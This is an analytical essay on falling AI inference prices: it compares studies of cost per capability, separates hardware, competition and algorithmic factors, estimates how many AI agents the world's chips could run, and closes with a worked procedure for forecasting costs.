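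Since October 2026, which model answers a ChatGPT user has depended largely on their subscription. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list GPT-6 Sol for most chats on the main paid plans and GPT-6 Luna for free and Go users. Leviim gives list prices of $2 and $10 per million input and output tokens for Sol, and $0.10 and $0.50 for Luna, a twentieth as much. A hard question from a free user therefore usually goes to a much cheaper model than an easy question from a subscriber.

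Changes to a router can also hide a loss of quality. Suppose 90% of queries are easy, and a small model answers 98% of them correctly for one unit each. The other 10% are hard, and a large model answers 80% of them correctly for 20 units each. The small model would get 20% of the hard queries right. The provider then saves money by sending half of the hard queries to the small model.

| | All hard queries to large model | Half of hard queries to large model | Change |
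|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per query | 2.9 units | 1.95 units | −33% |
| Correct answers, all queries | 96.2% | 93.2% | −3 points |
| Correct answers, hard queries | 80% | 50% | −30 points |
| Total cost ÷ correct answers | 3.0 units | 2.1 units | −31% |

The system has become much worse at hard queries, but the easy ones keep its overall score high. The 31% fall in average cost per correct answer therefore doesn't show that the same capability has become 31% cheaper. A cost trend for a service with a router is reliable only if success on hard queries, measured separately, hasn't fallen.

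## How fast the price of a capability has fallen, and why the best costs more

The fourth premise of the argument from chip prices is that the computation a capability needs is fixed or falls at a known rate. Price data contradict the claim that it is fixed. The lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell roughly 5- to 13-fold a year between 2023 and 2026, while computing per dollar grew only 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year. It is also doubtful that the rate is known, because published estimates of the annual fall range from 1.7-fold to 900-fold. Meanwhile, running the best available model became more expensive.

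### Four measurements

In 2025, Epoch AI published an early estimate of how fast the price of a capability falls. Epoch took the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks and tracked the lowest price per million tokens among models that reached each score at later dates. GPT-4, for example, scored 33% on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, scored 53% and cost $0.12. A line fitted through these two models and four in between falls 40-fold a year. Across all the scores in the study, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

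Gundlach and colleagues instead priced a complete run of each benchmark. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted the equation

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t,

where t is time in years and logit(score) = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). The coefficient β₂ gives the annual change in cost for an unchanged score. Their main results cover only models that no earlier model beat on both score and cost. For these, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, 11.7-fold on AIME-style maths problems and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark. The last figure rests on 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost 50%.

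*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), an Epoch AI report, measures the cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of maths, science and games such as chess. This cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. A summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives annual falls of 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for maths.

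Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, takes a method from official price statistics. The simplest kind of price index follows each product's own price over time. By that measure, AI models became only 7% cheaper a year, because companies seldom change a model's price after release. Most of the improvement comes from new models that are better than the old ones and cost about the same. To capture it, Zhu estimated each model's ability from its benchmark scores and fitted

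log(price per token) = α + β × ability + δₜ,

where δₜ is the general level of prices in month t for a model of unchanged ability. With a typical β of 0.56, a model one standard deviation more capable costs 75% more. A new model that offers this extra ability at the old price therefore counts as a 43% price cut. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average list price rose slightly, but prices adjusted for ability fell by 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. The 95% interval for the annual fall is 10% to 59%.

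| Study | What it prices | Models | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | A million tokens | Cheapest at each score | 2021–2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run | Best combinations of score and cost | 2024–2025 | 4.7- to 11.7-fold |
| Roodman | A benchmark question | Cheapest at each score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |
| Zhu | A million tokens | All with an ability estimate | 2025–2026 | 1.7-fold |

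If computing per dollar grows by 49% a year, a 13-fold fall in price takes more than six years. Roodman and Bye calculate that AI has become cheaper six times as fast as computing did. On a log scale, a sixth of AI's rate is about 1.5-fold a year, close to the recent rate for AI chips. However, their computing series ends in 2001, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

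### Why the estimates differ

The price per token doesn't reflect how many tokens a model needs. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token as an old one but uses four times as many tokens, the cost of an answer falls only 2.5-fold. The price reversals that Chen and colleagues found arise in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues cite the growing number of tokens as one reason their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's from 2025.

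Short periods produce the most extreme rates. Epoch AI's steepest line, for the score that GPT-4o reached on GPQA-Diamond, is fitted to four models released within seven months. The fitted price fell 53-fold over that time, a rate of about 870-fold a year. Without the last model, Phi 4, the series would have ended with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the price would have fallen from $7.50 to $2.19 in a little over four months, a rate of about 29-fold a year. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not continue.

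The measured fall in price depends just as much on which models are counted. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model in their data, the annual price drop on GPQA-Diamond shrank from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold. For all models with public weights, it was only 1.2-fold. They suggest that many developers were trying to improve something else, such as speed or performance on other tasks. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model gets the higher rate, but one who chooses models for other reasons may save much less.

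Zhu's index falls so slowly partly because it covers the whole market, but even the cheapest model of above-median ability became only 1.6 times cheaper per token each year. The period also matters, since the index didn't fall at all between January and July 2026. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu found that prices fell sevenfold a year when every model counted equally and more than 20-fold when widely used models counted for more. The subset is small, but it shows that an index without usage weights can miss much of the change in the prices people actually pay.

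*The Price of Intelligence* stated in the abstract of its August version that the price buyers paid per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. Zhu withdrew that finding in November. Zhu had applied one set of token counts, measured in the summer of 2026, to every earlier month, so the counts could not show whether a model's token use had changed. The estimates per task were also too imprecise to tell a rise from a fall. They covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data, so they don't contradict the 13-fold figure.

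### New capabilities get cheaper faster than old ones

The annual fall in price also depends on how long a capability has existed. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of a newly reached score falls by 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, but by 32% a quarter two years later, or 4.7-fold a year. In their example from the early phase, a model in OpenAI's o3 series, released in January 2025, scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched the score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold fall.

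Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped models by score. Costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band on GPQA-Diamond and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. Models reached the low scores years before the high ones, so this may be the same effect of age.

In Epoch AI's 2025 data, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021. Two years later, the cheapest model with at least that score cost $0.20, a 300-fold fall. Over the next ten months, the price fell to $0.07, a rate of about 3.5-fold a year, compared with 17-fold a year over the first two years.

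Several things could cause the slowdown. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium when its model is the first to reach a score, until competitors catch up. That first model is also often larger than it needs to be, so smaller models trained on its output can replace it. Once a very small model can reach the score, there is little room to shrink it further.

A forecaster who measures the rate just after a capability appears will therefore greatly overestimate how far its cost will fall. At 75-fold a year, the cost would fall about 5,600-fold in two years. If the quarterly decline instead slows evenly from 66% to 32% over that time, the cost falls about 350-fold, so the forecast is off by a factor of 16.

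Prices fall unevenly. According to TechSpot, Roodman's cost series for FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. In Zhu's index, half of the total fall happened in two months, because several cheap and capable models entered the data then.

The hardware trend may be a reasonable guide to the price of old capabilities, since the price in the lowest GPQA-Diamond band has fallen 1.7-fold a year, only slightly faster than chips have improved. The trend leaves most of the fall in the price of new capabilities unexplained.

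### Hardware, competition and algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the fall in price. They began with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so none can charge much more than its costs, and changes in price should mostly reflect changes in cost. They attributed the difference between the overall trend and the open-weight trend to competition. They then divided the open-weight trend by the improvement in hardware and called the result algorithmic progress.

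| Annual factor | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall in cost, open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Competition (first row ÷ second row) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithms (second row ÷ hardware) | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Algorithmic progress here means anything that lets a model reach the same score with less computation, including better training data, distillation and mixtures of experts.

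The hardware factor appears to contain a small mistake. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, and Gundlach and colleagues treat this as a 30% fall in cost, which gives a factor of 1 ÷ 0.70 = 1.43. But if a dollar buys 30% more computing, the factor is 1.30 and the cost falls by about 23%. The correction raises the estimates of algorithmic progress from 3.2 and 3.3 to 3.5 and 3.6. Using Epoch AI's more recent hardware estimate of 49% would lower both to 3.1. These changes are small compared with the statistical uncertainty, since the 90% interval for the original GPQA-Diamond figure runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

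The estimate for competition is weaker. On GPQA-Diamond, the intervals for all models and for open-weight models overlap almost completely, so a factor of 1.2 could be due to chance. The method also assumes that closed models became more efficient at the same rate as open ones. If OpenAI or Google improved efficiency faster, the estimate for competition would include their technical lead.

Other evidence suggests that competition did matter at times. Gundlach and colleagues saw a sudden price drop among models scoring 40–60% on GPQA-Diamond, but not among open-weight models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price premium on reasoning models shrank from a factor of 83 to 0.51 within two quarters, and attributes this to the release of DeepSeek R1. Chips improve by about a fifth in that time, so hardware can explain almost none of the change.

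### One hardware factor for every model

Even after correcting 1.43 to 1.30, the method has a larger problem. It divides every model's price trend by the same hardware factor, though earlier comparisons showed that this factor can vary widely. DeepSeek R1 became 7 to 20 times cheaper to run on a GB200 rack than on H100s, while peak computing per dollar improved only 1.6-fold. At the other extreme, a model limited by memory bandwidth gained about 8% a year.

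The choice of factor determines how much of the price fall remains to be attributed to algorithms. The table starts from the 4.6-fold annual fall in price for open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond.

| Basis for the hardware factor | Annual hardware factor | Left for algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 1.08 | 4.3 |
| Computing per dollar, 30% growth | 1.30 | 3.5 |
| Computing per dollar, 49% growth | 1.49 | 3.1 |
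| Capacity for AI agents per dollar | about 2.6 | 1.7 |

The last row is a rough calculation. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing could do almost 1.8 times as much agent work. Combined with 49% more computing per dollar, this gives about 2.6 times as much agent work per dollar. The same fall in price could thus imply very fast or fairly slow algorithmic progress, depending on the workload.

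Even for one model, no single factor captures how much hardware contributed to the fall in cost, because some savings need both a new chip and a new model. Suppose a task costs $8 with a dense model on an old chip and $4 with the same model on a new chip. A mixture of experts costs $6 on the old chip and $1 on the new one, where its experts fit on chips with fast links. Changing both the chip and the model cuts the cost eightfold, from $8 to $1. If the chip is changed first, hardware accounts for a factor of 2 and the model for 4, but if the model is changed first, hardware accounts for 6 and the model for about 1.3.

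In the cost equation, this joint saving appears as higher utilization u, which depends on both the chip and the model. The algorithmic factor of about three is therefore best understood as the part of the price fall that the assumed hardware trend doesn't explain. Forecasters who use it should pair it with the hardware factor used to derive it. Combining 3.2 with a different hardware factor, 1.30, gives a 4.2-fold annual fall instead of the 4.6-fold fall observed in the data.

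### Why the best model costs more

According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching a given score fell. The evidence for the rise is limited because few models set records. The regressions for record-setting models include seven data points on GPQA-Diamond and five on each of the other two benchmarks.

Both trends can hold at once. In a made-up example, the cost of reaching any given score falls to a fifth every year, while each new record costs three times as much as the previous record did when it was set.

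| Score | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $1.00 (record) | $0.20 | $0.04 |
| 80% | – | $3.00 (record) | $0.60 |
| 90% | – | – | $9.00 (record) |

In year 2, a buyer who is satisfied with 70% pays 4 cents instead of a dollar, while one who always wants the best model pays $9. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* links the rising costs to reasoning models. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to set a record with one version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

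Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress in scores came from higher spending. On GPQA-Diamond, the logit of the score rose by 1.30 a year among the most cost-effective models, but by only 0.68 at constant cost. A score of 50% would rise to 79% in a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second. About half of the progress therefore accompanied higher spending. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, the share was only 15–20%. The researchers think reinforcement learning may have improved scores there without directly raising the cost of inference.

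### Whether the higher costs last

The philosopher Toby Ord takes a less favorable view of reinforcement learning. He points out that forecasts of the tasks AI agents will be able to do usually leave out the cost of doing them. Over seven years, models' parameter counts grew 4,000-fold and the tokens used per task grew about 100,000-fold. If models used all their parameters for every token, computation per task would have grown 400-million-fold, or 17-fold a year. The true figure is lower because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Part of the growth also reflects larger tasks, which went from a few seconds of human work to a few hours.

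Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. If so, much of the cost of progress recurs with every use, whereas a developer pays for training only once.

Ord also estimates that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computation to achieve what 100 times more inference achieves. In two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model, 100 times more inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more training raised it from about 33% to 66%. Since the gain from training is roughly half the gain from inference, matching the latter would take two 100-fold increases in training, or 10,000 times more. Using the gains of 60 and 33 points without rounding their ratio to two gives about 4,300, so the estimate is sensitive to small differences in reading the charts.

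Jean-Stanislas Denain, replying in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agrees that new abilities often need long outputs and cost a lot at first, but argues that these costs don't last. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, a rate of about fivefold a year.

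The price per token can also mislead in the opposite direction. In this example, the number of tokens fell 8.6-fold and the cost threefold, so the price per token must have almost tripled. An index of token prices that ignored ability would have shown a steep rise, even though buyers paid a third as much for the same score.

Denain estimates that the price of a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At those rates, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. Denain attributes the fall to smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, shorter reasoning, more efficient software and better chips. Denain also questions the 10,000-fold estimate, because it rests on a few data points from charts without numbers on the horizontal axis. In a study at much smaller scale, a newer training method improved scores more than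 twice as steeply as an older one. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation would reduce the estimate from 10,000-fold to 100-fold.

Ord's argument gives good reason to expect a high cost per use when a capability is new, and that cost can't be spread across more customers. Denain's evidence shows that the cost of a fixed capability can then fall quickly. The FrontierMath comparison covers only two models at one score, but the broader price data support the same conclusion. Someone who always needs the newest capability won't necessarily pay less.

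How long buyers must wait for a new capability to become affordable depends on both trends. Suppose the cost at release grows by a factor g from one year's best model to the next, and the cost of each capability then falls by a factor d a year. For a buyer with a fixed budget, the wait grows by

ln g ÷ ln d

years for every year of progress at the frontier. If g is 3 and d is 10, the wait grows by about six months a year. New capabilities still reach the buyer, but a year of frontier progress takes about a year and a half to arrive. If g is 18 and d is 5, the wait grows by 1.8 years a year, and the buyer falls behind quickly. The measured ranges allow both cases, so Denain's point that costs fall fast doesn't settle whether the best AI will remain affordable.

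### Benchmarks, margins and subsidies

Benchmark scores can make the price of a capability seem to fall faster than it does. A small model may match a large one on a test because its developers trained it for that kind of test or its training data included the questions. Denain notes that small models distilled from larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle overall, and considers Epoch AI's 2025 estimates unusually vulnerable to inflated benchmark scores.

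Those estimates may overstate how fast prices fell. Phi 4 is the last and cheapest model in 9 of the study's 21 price series, but it doesn't appear in the series for Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. For GPT-4o's level of performance, the fitted price fell about 180-fold a year on Chatbot Arena and 870-fold on the GPQA-Diamond exam. The periods differ slightly and both are short, but a gap that large suggests that the exam scores overstated the cheap models' ability.

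Zhu tested for the problem more systematically. Of nine important benchmarks that Zhu could check, six behaved differently for models from different years, as they would if newer models had seen the questions in training. Other differences between the models could also cause this. Removing the six barely changed the ranking of models but greatly changed the price index, which depends on how far apart the models are in ability. In two of Zhu's three versions of the index, the annual fall shrank from 53% to 30% and from 59% to 32%. The third version also showed a slower fall, but the difference was within the margin of error.

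Even a large bias wouldn't remove the trend. Suppose a model that truly matches an older one costs four times as much as a small model that matches only the older one's score. A measured price fall of 13-fold a year is 169-fold over two years. The true fall would be 42-fold, or 6.5-fold a year, which is still much faster than hardware prices fall.

Useful work also involves costs that benchmarks leave out. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article lists retries, checking software and the person who approves the result, and predicts that the cost of finished work will fall much more slowly. If a person's check costs $1 per answer, the drop from $0.30 to $0.0004 in the o3 example reduces the total by 23%, from $1.30 to $1.00.

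Some of the fall in price may come from AI companies selling at a loss. The studies above use list prices, which include the seller's profit or loss and leave out private discounts. A growing subsidy would make costs seem to fall faster than they do, especially over short periods. If a company halved its price over seven months without reducing its costs, its costs would appear to be falling 3.3-fold a year.

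A subsidy matters less over several years, because a company can't increase it forever. A 13-fold annual fall in price comes to about 2,200-fold in three years. If prices equaled costs at the start and covered only a fifth of them at the end, costs would still have fallen 440-fold, or 7.6-fold a year.

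## Forecasts built on arithmetic, on memory and on measured tokens

Forecasters also use computing trends to estimate how many AI workers the world's chips could run. Their estimates depend heavily on the unit they count in. For the same stock of chips, counting arithmetic can give an estimate of a hundred thousand workers, while counting tokens can give tens of millions.

### OpenAI's workers in FLOP and in tokens

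In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could run with GPT-5, counting only tasks the model could already do. It assumed, based on press reports, that OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s. At a utilization of 5–30%, these could do roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate from ChatGPT's traffic came to about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion.

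The harder step is deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full day. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

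Other forecasters have divided a stock of computing by the needs of a human brain. If a brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, OpenAI's chips could run

10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 86,400) ≈ 116,000 workers,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and calls it about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only about 60 times 116,000. The table shows what the same 10²⁵ FLOP a day gives under each assumption.

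| What one worker needs per day | Number of workers |
|---|---|
| A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 24 hours | 116,000 |
| A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 8 hours | 347,000 |
| 8 million tokens (METR tasks, high end) | 2.4 million |
| 800,000 tokens (METR tasks, low end) | 24 million |
| 240,000 tokens (human thinking speed) | 79 million |

Working hours account for a factor of three in the gap, because the brain calculation covers 24 hours of thinking a day and the token calculation covers eight. The rest comes from the computation per hour. A person thinking at 380 words a minute uses about 8 tokens a second, so a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per token, at least 200 times what GPT-5 uses. GPT-5 loses some of this advantage because it writes more tokens than a person would think for the same task.

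The estimate of the brain's computing power is also very uncertain. Moravec's estimate would give 1.2 million workers, while Kurzweil's higher estimate would give 12,000. The token method at least starts from work that a model has done, so it is the better guide to what OpenAI's chips could do in 2025.

The choice also affects the trend. If a new model does the same tasks with half the tokens, and each token takes as much computation as before, the same chips can run twice as many workers. A forecaster who divides by the computation the brain needs would miss this, because that number stays fixed.

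Counting tokens doesn't make different kinds of work comparable. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that the world's chips could run 6.8 million "digital employees". They could match the output of 68 to 680 million people when writing code and documents, but would be no faster than people when clicking through ordinary desktop software, partly because agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

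### How request length changes capacity

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips could produce. It covers the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. It assumes that they all run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, and that each user receives at least 35 tokens per second.

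For a GB200 rack with B users, who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, the time in milliseconds to serve everyone is roughly the larger of

1.5 × B  and  869 + 0.5 × B.

The left-hand term is the time for arithmetic. The right-hand term is the time for moving data: 869 milliseconds to read the parameters once for each of the 1,000 output tokens, plus half a millisecond per user for saved text. Only the larger term counts because the software can process one group's prompts while it writes another group's answers. The terms are equal at 869 users, and adding users beyond that doesn't raise the rack's output. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches this limit at 130 users.

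Real chips are slower than this. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 InferenceX runs and found that the model fit best at 65% of peak arithmetic, 30% of peak memory bandwidth and a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. With these corrections, and allowing for speculative decoding, the estimate for one GB200 rack fell from 640,000 output tokens per second to 400,000.

The second column below shows Epoch AI's totals for all the racks. The third column adds the input tokens that the chips also process.

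| Request | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

Capacity falls 40-fold from the first row to the last if we count output tokens, but less than threefold if we count all tokens. Most of the drop in output tokens is because long requests contain much more input per token of output.

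The lowest figure is probably too pessimistic for AI agents. Epoch AI treated every request as new, whereas the results for most of an agent's input are already saved in the KV cache. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that chips can reuse saved results for over 95% of the input in its benchmark of coding agents. If 95% of a 128,000-token prompt is already in the cache, the chips process only 6,400 new tokens, although they must still store and read the whole cache.

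A few long requests can use up most of the capacity. Suppose 90% of output tokens come from the shortest type of request and 10% from the longest. Using Epoch AI's figures, the chips can produce

1 ÷ (0.9 ÷ 20 + 0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 4.1 billion

output tokens per second, a fifth of what they could produce if every request were short. Epoch AI projects that capacity for a fixed model and request length will grow about 3.4-fold a year, so this change in the mix would cancel 1.3 years of growth.

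Quilici and colleagues write that long agent sessions grew rapidly after November 2025 and now dominate AI providers' traffic. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

If the mix of requests stays the same, their length has little effect on how fast capacity grows. Epoch AI found that capacity grew about 3.4-fold a year for all three types of request, even though the chips' total memory bandwidth grew faster, at 4.1-fold. Arithmetic becomes the bottleneck in the long run because it grows more slowly than bandwidth.

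Estimates of demand are equally rough. Epoch AI calculated that if every software developer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The chips could meet anywhere from an eighth of this demand to 100 times as much.

Token counts at Google and across the industry have grown about tenfold a year, almost three times as fast as capacity. At that pace, even a 100-fold surplus would last a little over four years. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage is likely soon, especially for long requests. But the industry's counts include tokens from small models, which take much less computation per token than Kimi K2.6, so the counts may greatly overstate the growth in demand for large models.

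### Counting agents by memory

In October 2026, Epoch AI made a new estimate based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI chips. Li and Bye (2026) explain in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that this supply limits how many chips companies can make. Epoch AI converted projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 into a number of GB300-equivalent chips, then multiplied that number by how many agents one such chip can run at once.

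The result was 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents using the most capable models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is cheaper to run, it was about 1.9 billion. That is 11 times the 171 million figure, mainly because of the choice of model. The world's capacity would take about two years to grow that much at 3.4-fold a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls the figure of nearly 2 billion an upper bound.

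The workload matters too, because a chip can run more agents if each one is allowed to work more slowly. AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can run while meeting a speed target. According to NVIDIA, the targets for DeepSeek-V4-Pro include 20 and 60 tokens per second per agent.

An agent here is one continuously running session, whereas each of the 7 million workers in the 2025 estimate was a day's worth of human output. Li and Bye convert agents into employees by hours alone. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so 1.9 billion agents run for as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees work.

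Hours are a poor measure of an AI agent's output. An agent that writes 20 tokens per second without a break produces 1.7 million tokens a day. If it needs as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, it does the equivalent of between a fifth of a human workday and a little over two workdays. Counting hours would put its output at three workdays, because 24 hours is three eight-hour days.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* avoids some of this confusion by giving the number of copies and their speed separately. It projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. The same capacity can be counted as 1 million sessions, the combined thinking speed of 50 million people, or the weekly thinking time of 210 million full-time employees.

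Estimating the agents' revenue requires another assumption. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing earned money at current token prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. A reader, Duane McMullen, objects that token prices have been halving every quarter. If that continued for a year, the same tokens would earn a sixteenth as much, or $160 billion to $330 billion. The objection is weaker for companies that keep replacing their models with better ones at similar prices, because the steep price declines apply to work of constant quality.

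Counting chips by their high-bandwidth memory also misses some designs. *the case for more fine grained tracking of compute for ai* points out that Groq and Cerebras build memory into their processors. Groq's chip has no high-bandwidth memory, yet it moves data about 15 times as fast as a B200.

### The Inference Performance Index

Neither a chip's arithmetic rate nor its memory is enough to predict how fast it will run a model. The GB300 has 1.5 times the GB200's peak 4-bit arithmetic rate, 1.5 times its memory size and the same memory bandwidth. Yet SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports that the GB300 ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro up to 2.83 times as fast, because its larger memory allowed the work to be divided more efficiently between chips.

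In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index to compare chips by the work they do when running models. Jason Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) adds memory and communication between chips to the usual measure, FLOP/s. The index expresses each chip's performance as a number of GB300s, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026).

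The 4.6-fold yearly growth in agent capacity mentioned earlier comes from this index. If it continued for three years, capacity would grow 97-fold, compared with 18-fold at the 2.6-fold rate for 8-bit computing. Extending the faster rate that far is risky because a year of unusually large gains in memory and communication may not recur.

One index can't rank chips correctly for every workload. Suppose a job on a baseline chip spends 80% of its time on arithmetic and 20% on reading memory, one after the other. A chip with twice the arithmetic rate does the job 1 ÷ (0.8 ÷ 2 + 0.2) = 1.67 times as fast, while a chip with twice the memory bandwidth does it only 1.11 times as fast. For a job with the opposite shares, the two speedups are reversed. On an index that gives arithmetic and memory equal weight, both chips score 1.33, although each is 50% faster than the other at one of the jobs.

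Real measurements vary even more. Nexithon Technologies cites results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system from MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark published in late November. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user. Total output differs 61-fold on the same type of hardware, so a single score depends on the level of speed and traffic assumed.

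Researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London rejected a single ranking for this reason. Their benchmark, described in EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), reports cost, speed and accuracy separately and runs tasks at their natural lengths. They note that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest. An index for agents is still useful for tracking the world's total capacity to run them, but a company that mainly serves short questions needs different weights.

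### A procedure for forecasting the cost of a capability

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by starting from a workload and measuring what it costs:

1. **Fix the task set and the score.** Choose real tasks, and decide what counts as success and how often the system must succeed.
2. **Measure the cost of every task on current hardware.** Include failed attempts and checking, and keep the individual costs as well as the average.
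3. **Project hardware gains for that workload.** Run the same model on two generations of chips at the speed users need, and compare costs separately for short and long tasks.
4. **Project efficiency gains separately.** Compare older and newer models on the same chips at the same score. The 13-fold annual fall in price that Roodman and Bye report already includes cheaper hardware, so multiplying it by a hardware gain would count that gain twice.
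5. **Vary the input mix.** Recalculate the average with more of the expensive tasks.
6. **Report the mean and the tail.** The tail can be the average cost of the most expensive 5% of tasks.

A hypothetical software company wants to know what it will cost in two years to have an AI agent fix the bugs its customers report. It collects 200 past reports and requires the agent to fix 90% of them, counting a bug as fixed if the fix passes an engineer's tests. Today's best agent meets this standard. The company sorts the reports by length.

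To estimate hardware gains, the company runs the same agent on its current chips and on the previous generation. The newer chips cut the cost by a factor of 2 for short tasks, 1.5 for long ones and 1.25 for very long ones, where memory is the bottleneck. The company assumes that the next generation will arrive within two years and bring the same gains. It also assumes that better models will need a quarter of the computation for every type of task.

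| | Short | Long | Very long | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 80% | 15% | 5% | – |
| Cost per task today | $0.50 | $6.00 | $30.00 | $2.80 |
| After hardware gains | $0.25 | $4.00 | $24.00 | $2.00 |
| After hardware and efficiency gains | $0.06 | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.50 |

Hardware reduces the mean cost by only 29%. Epoch AI's general trend of 49% a year would have suggested a 55% reduction, because it doesn't reflect the weight of very long tasks, which are 5% of the tasks but 54% of today's cost. The 54% figure is based on just ten of the 200 reports, so the company should measure more very long tasks before relying on the mean.

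The efficiency gain is the least certain number, so the company tries half and twice the gain it first assumed. It also tests a mix in which very long tasks grow from 5% to 15% of the total and short ones shrink to 70%, which might happen once staff learn what the agent can do.

| Efficiency gain over two years | Mean, same mix | Mean, more very long tasks | Most expensive 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $1.00 | $2.19 | $12.00 |
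| 4-fold | $0.50 | $1.09 | $6.00 |
| 8-fold | $0.25 | $0.55 | $3.00 |

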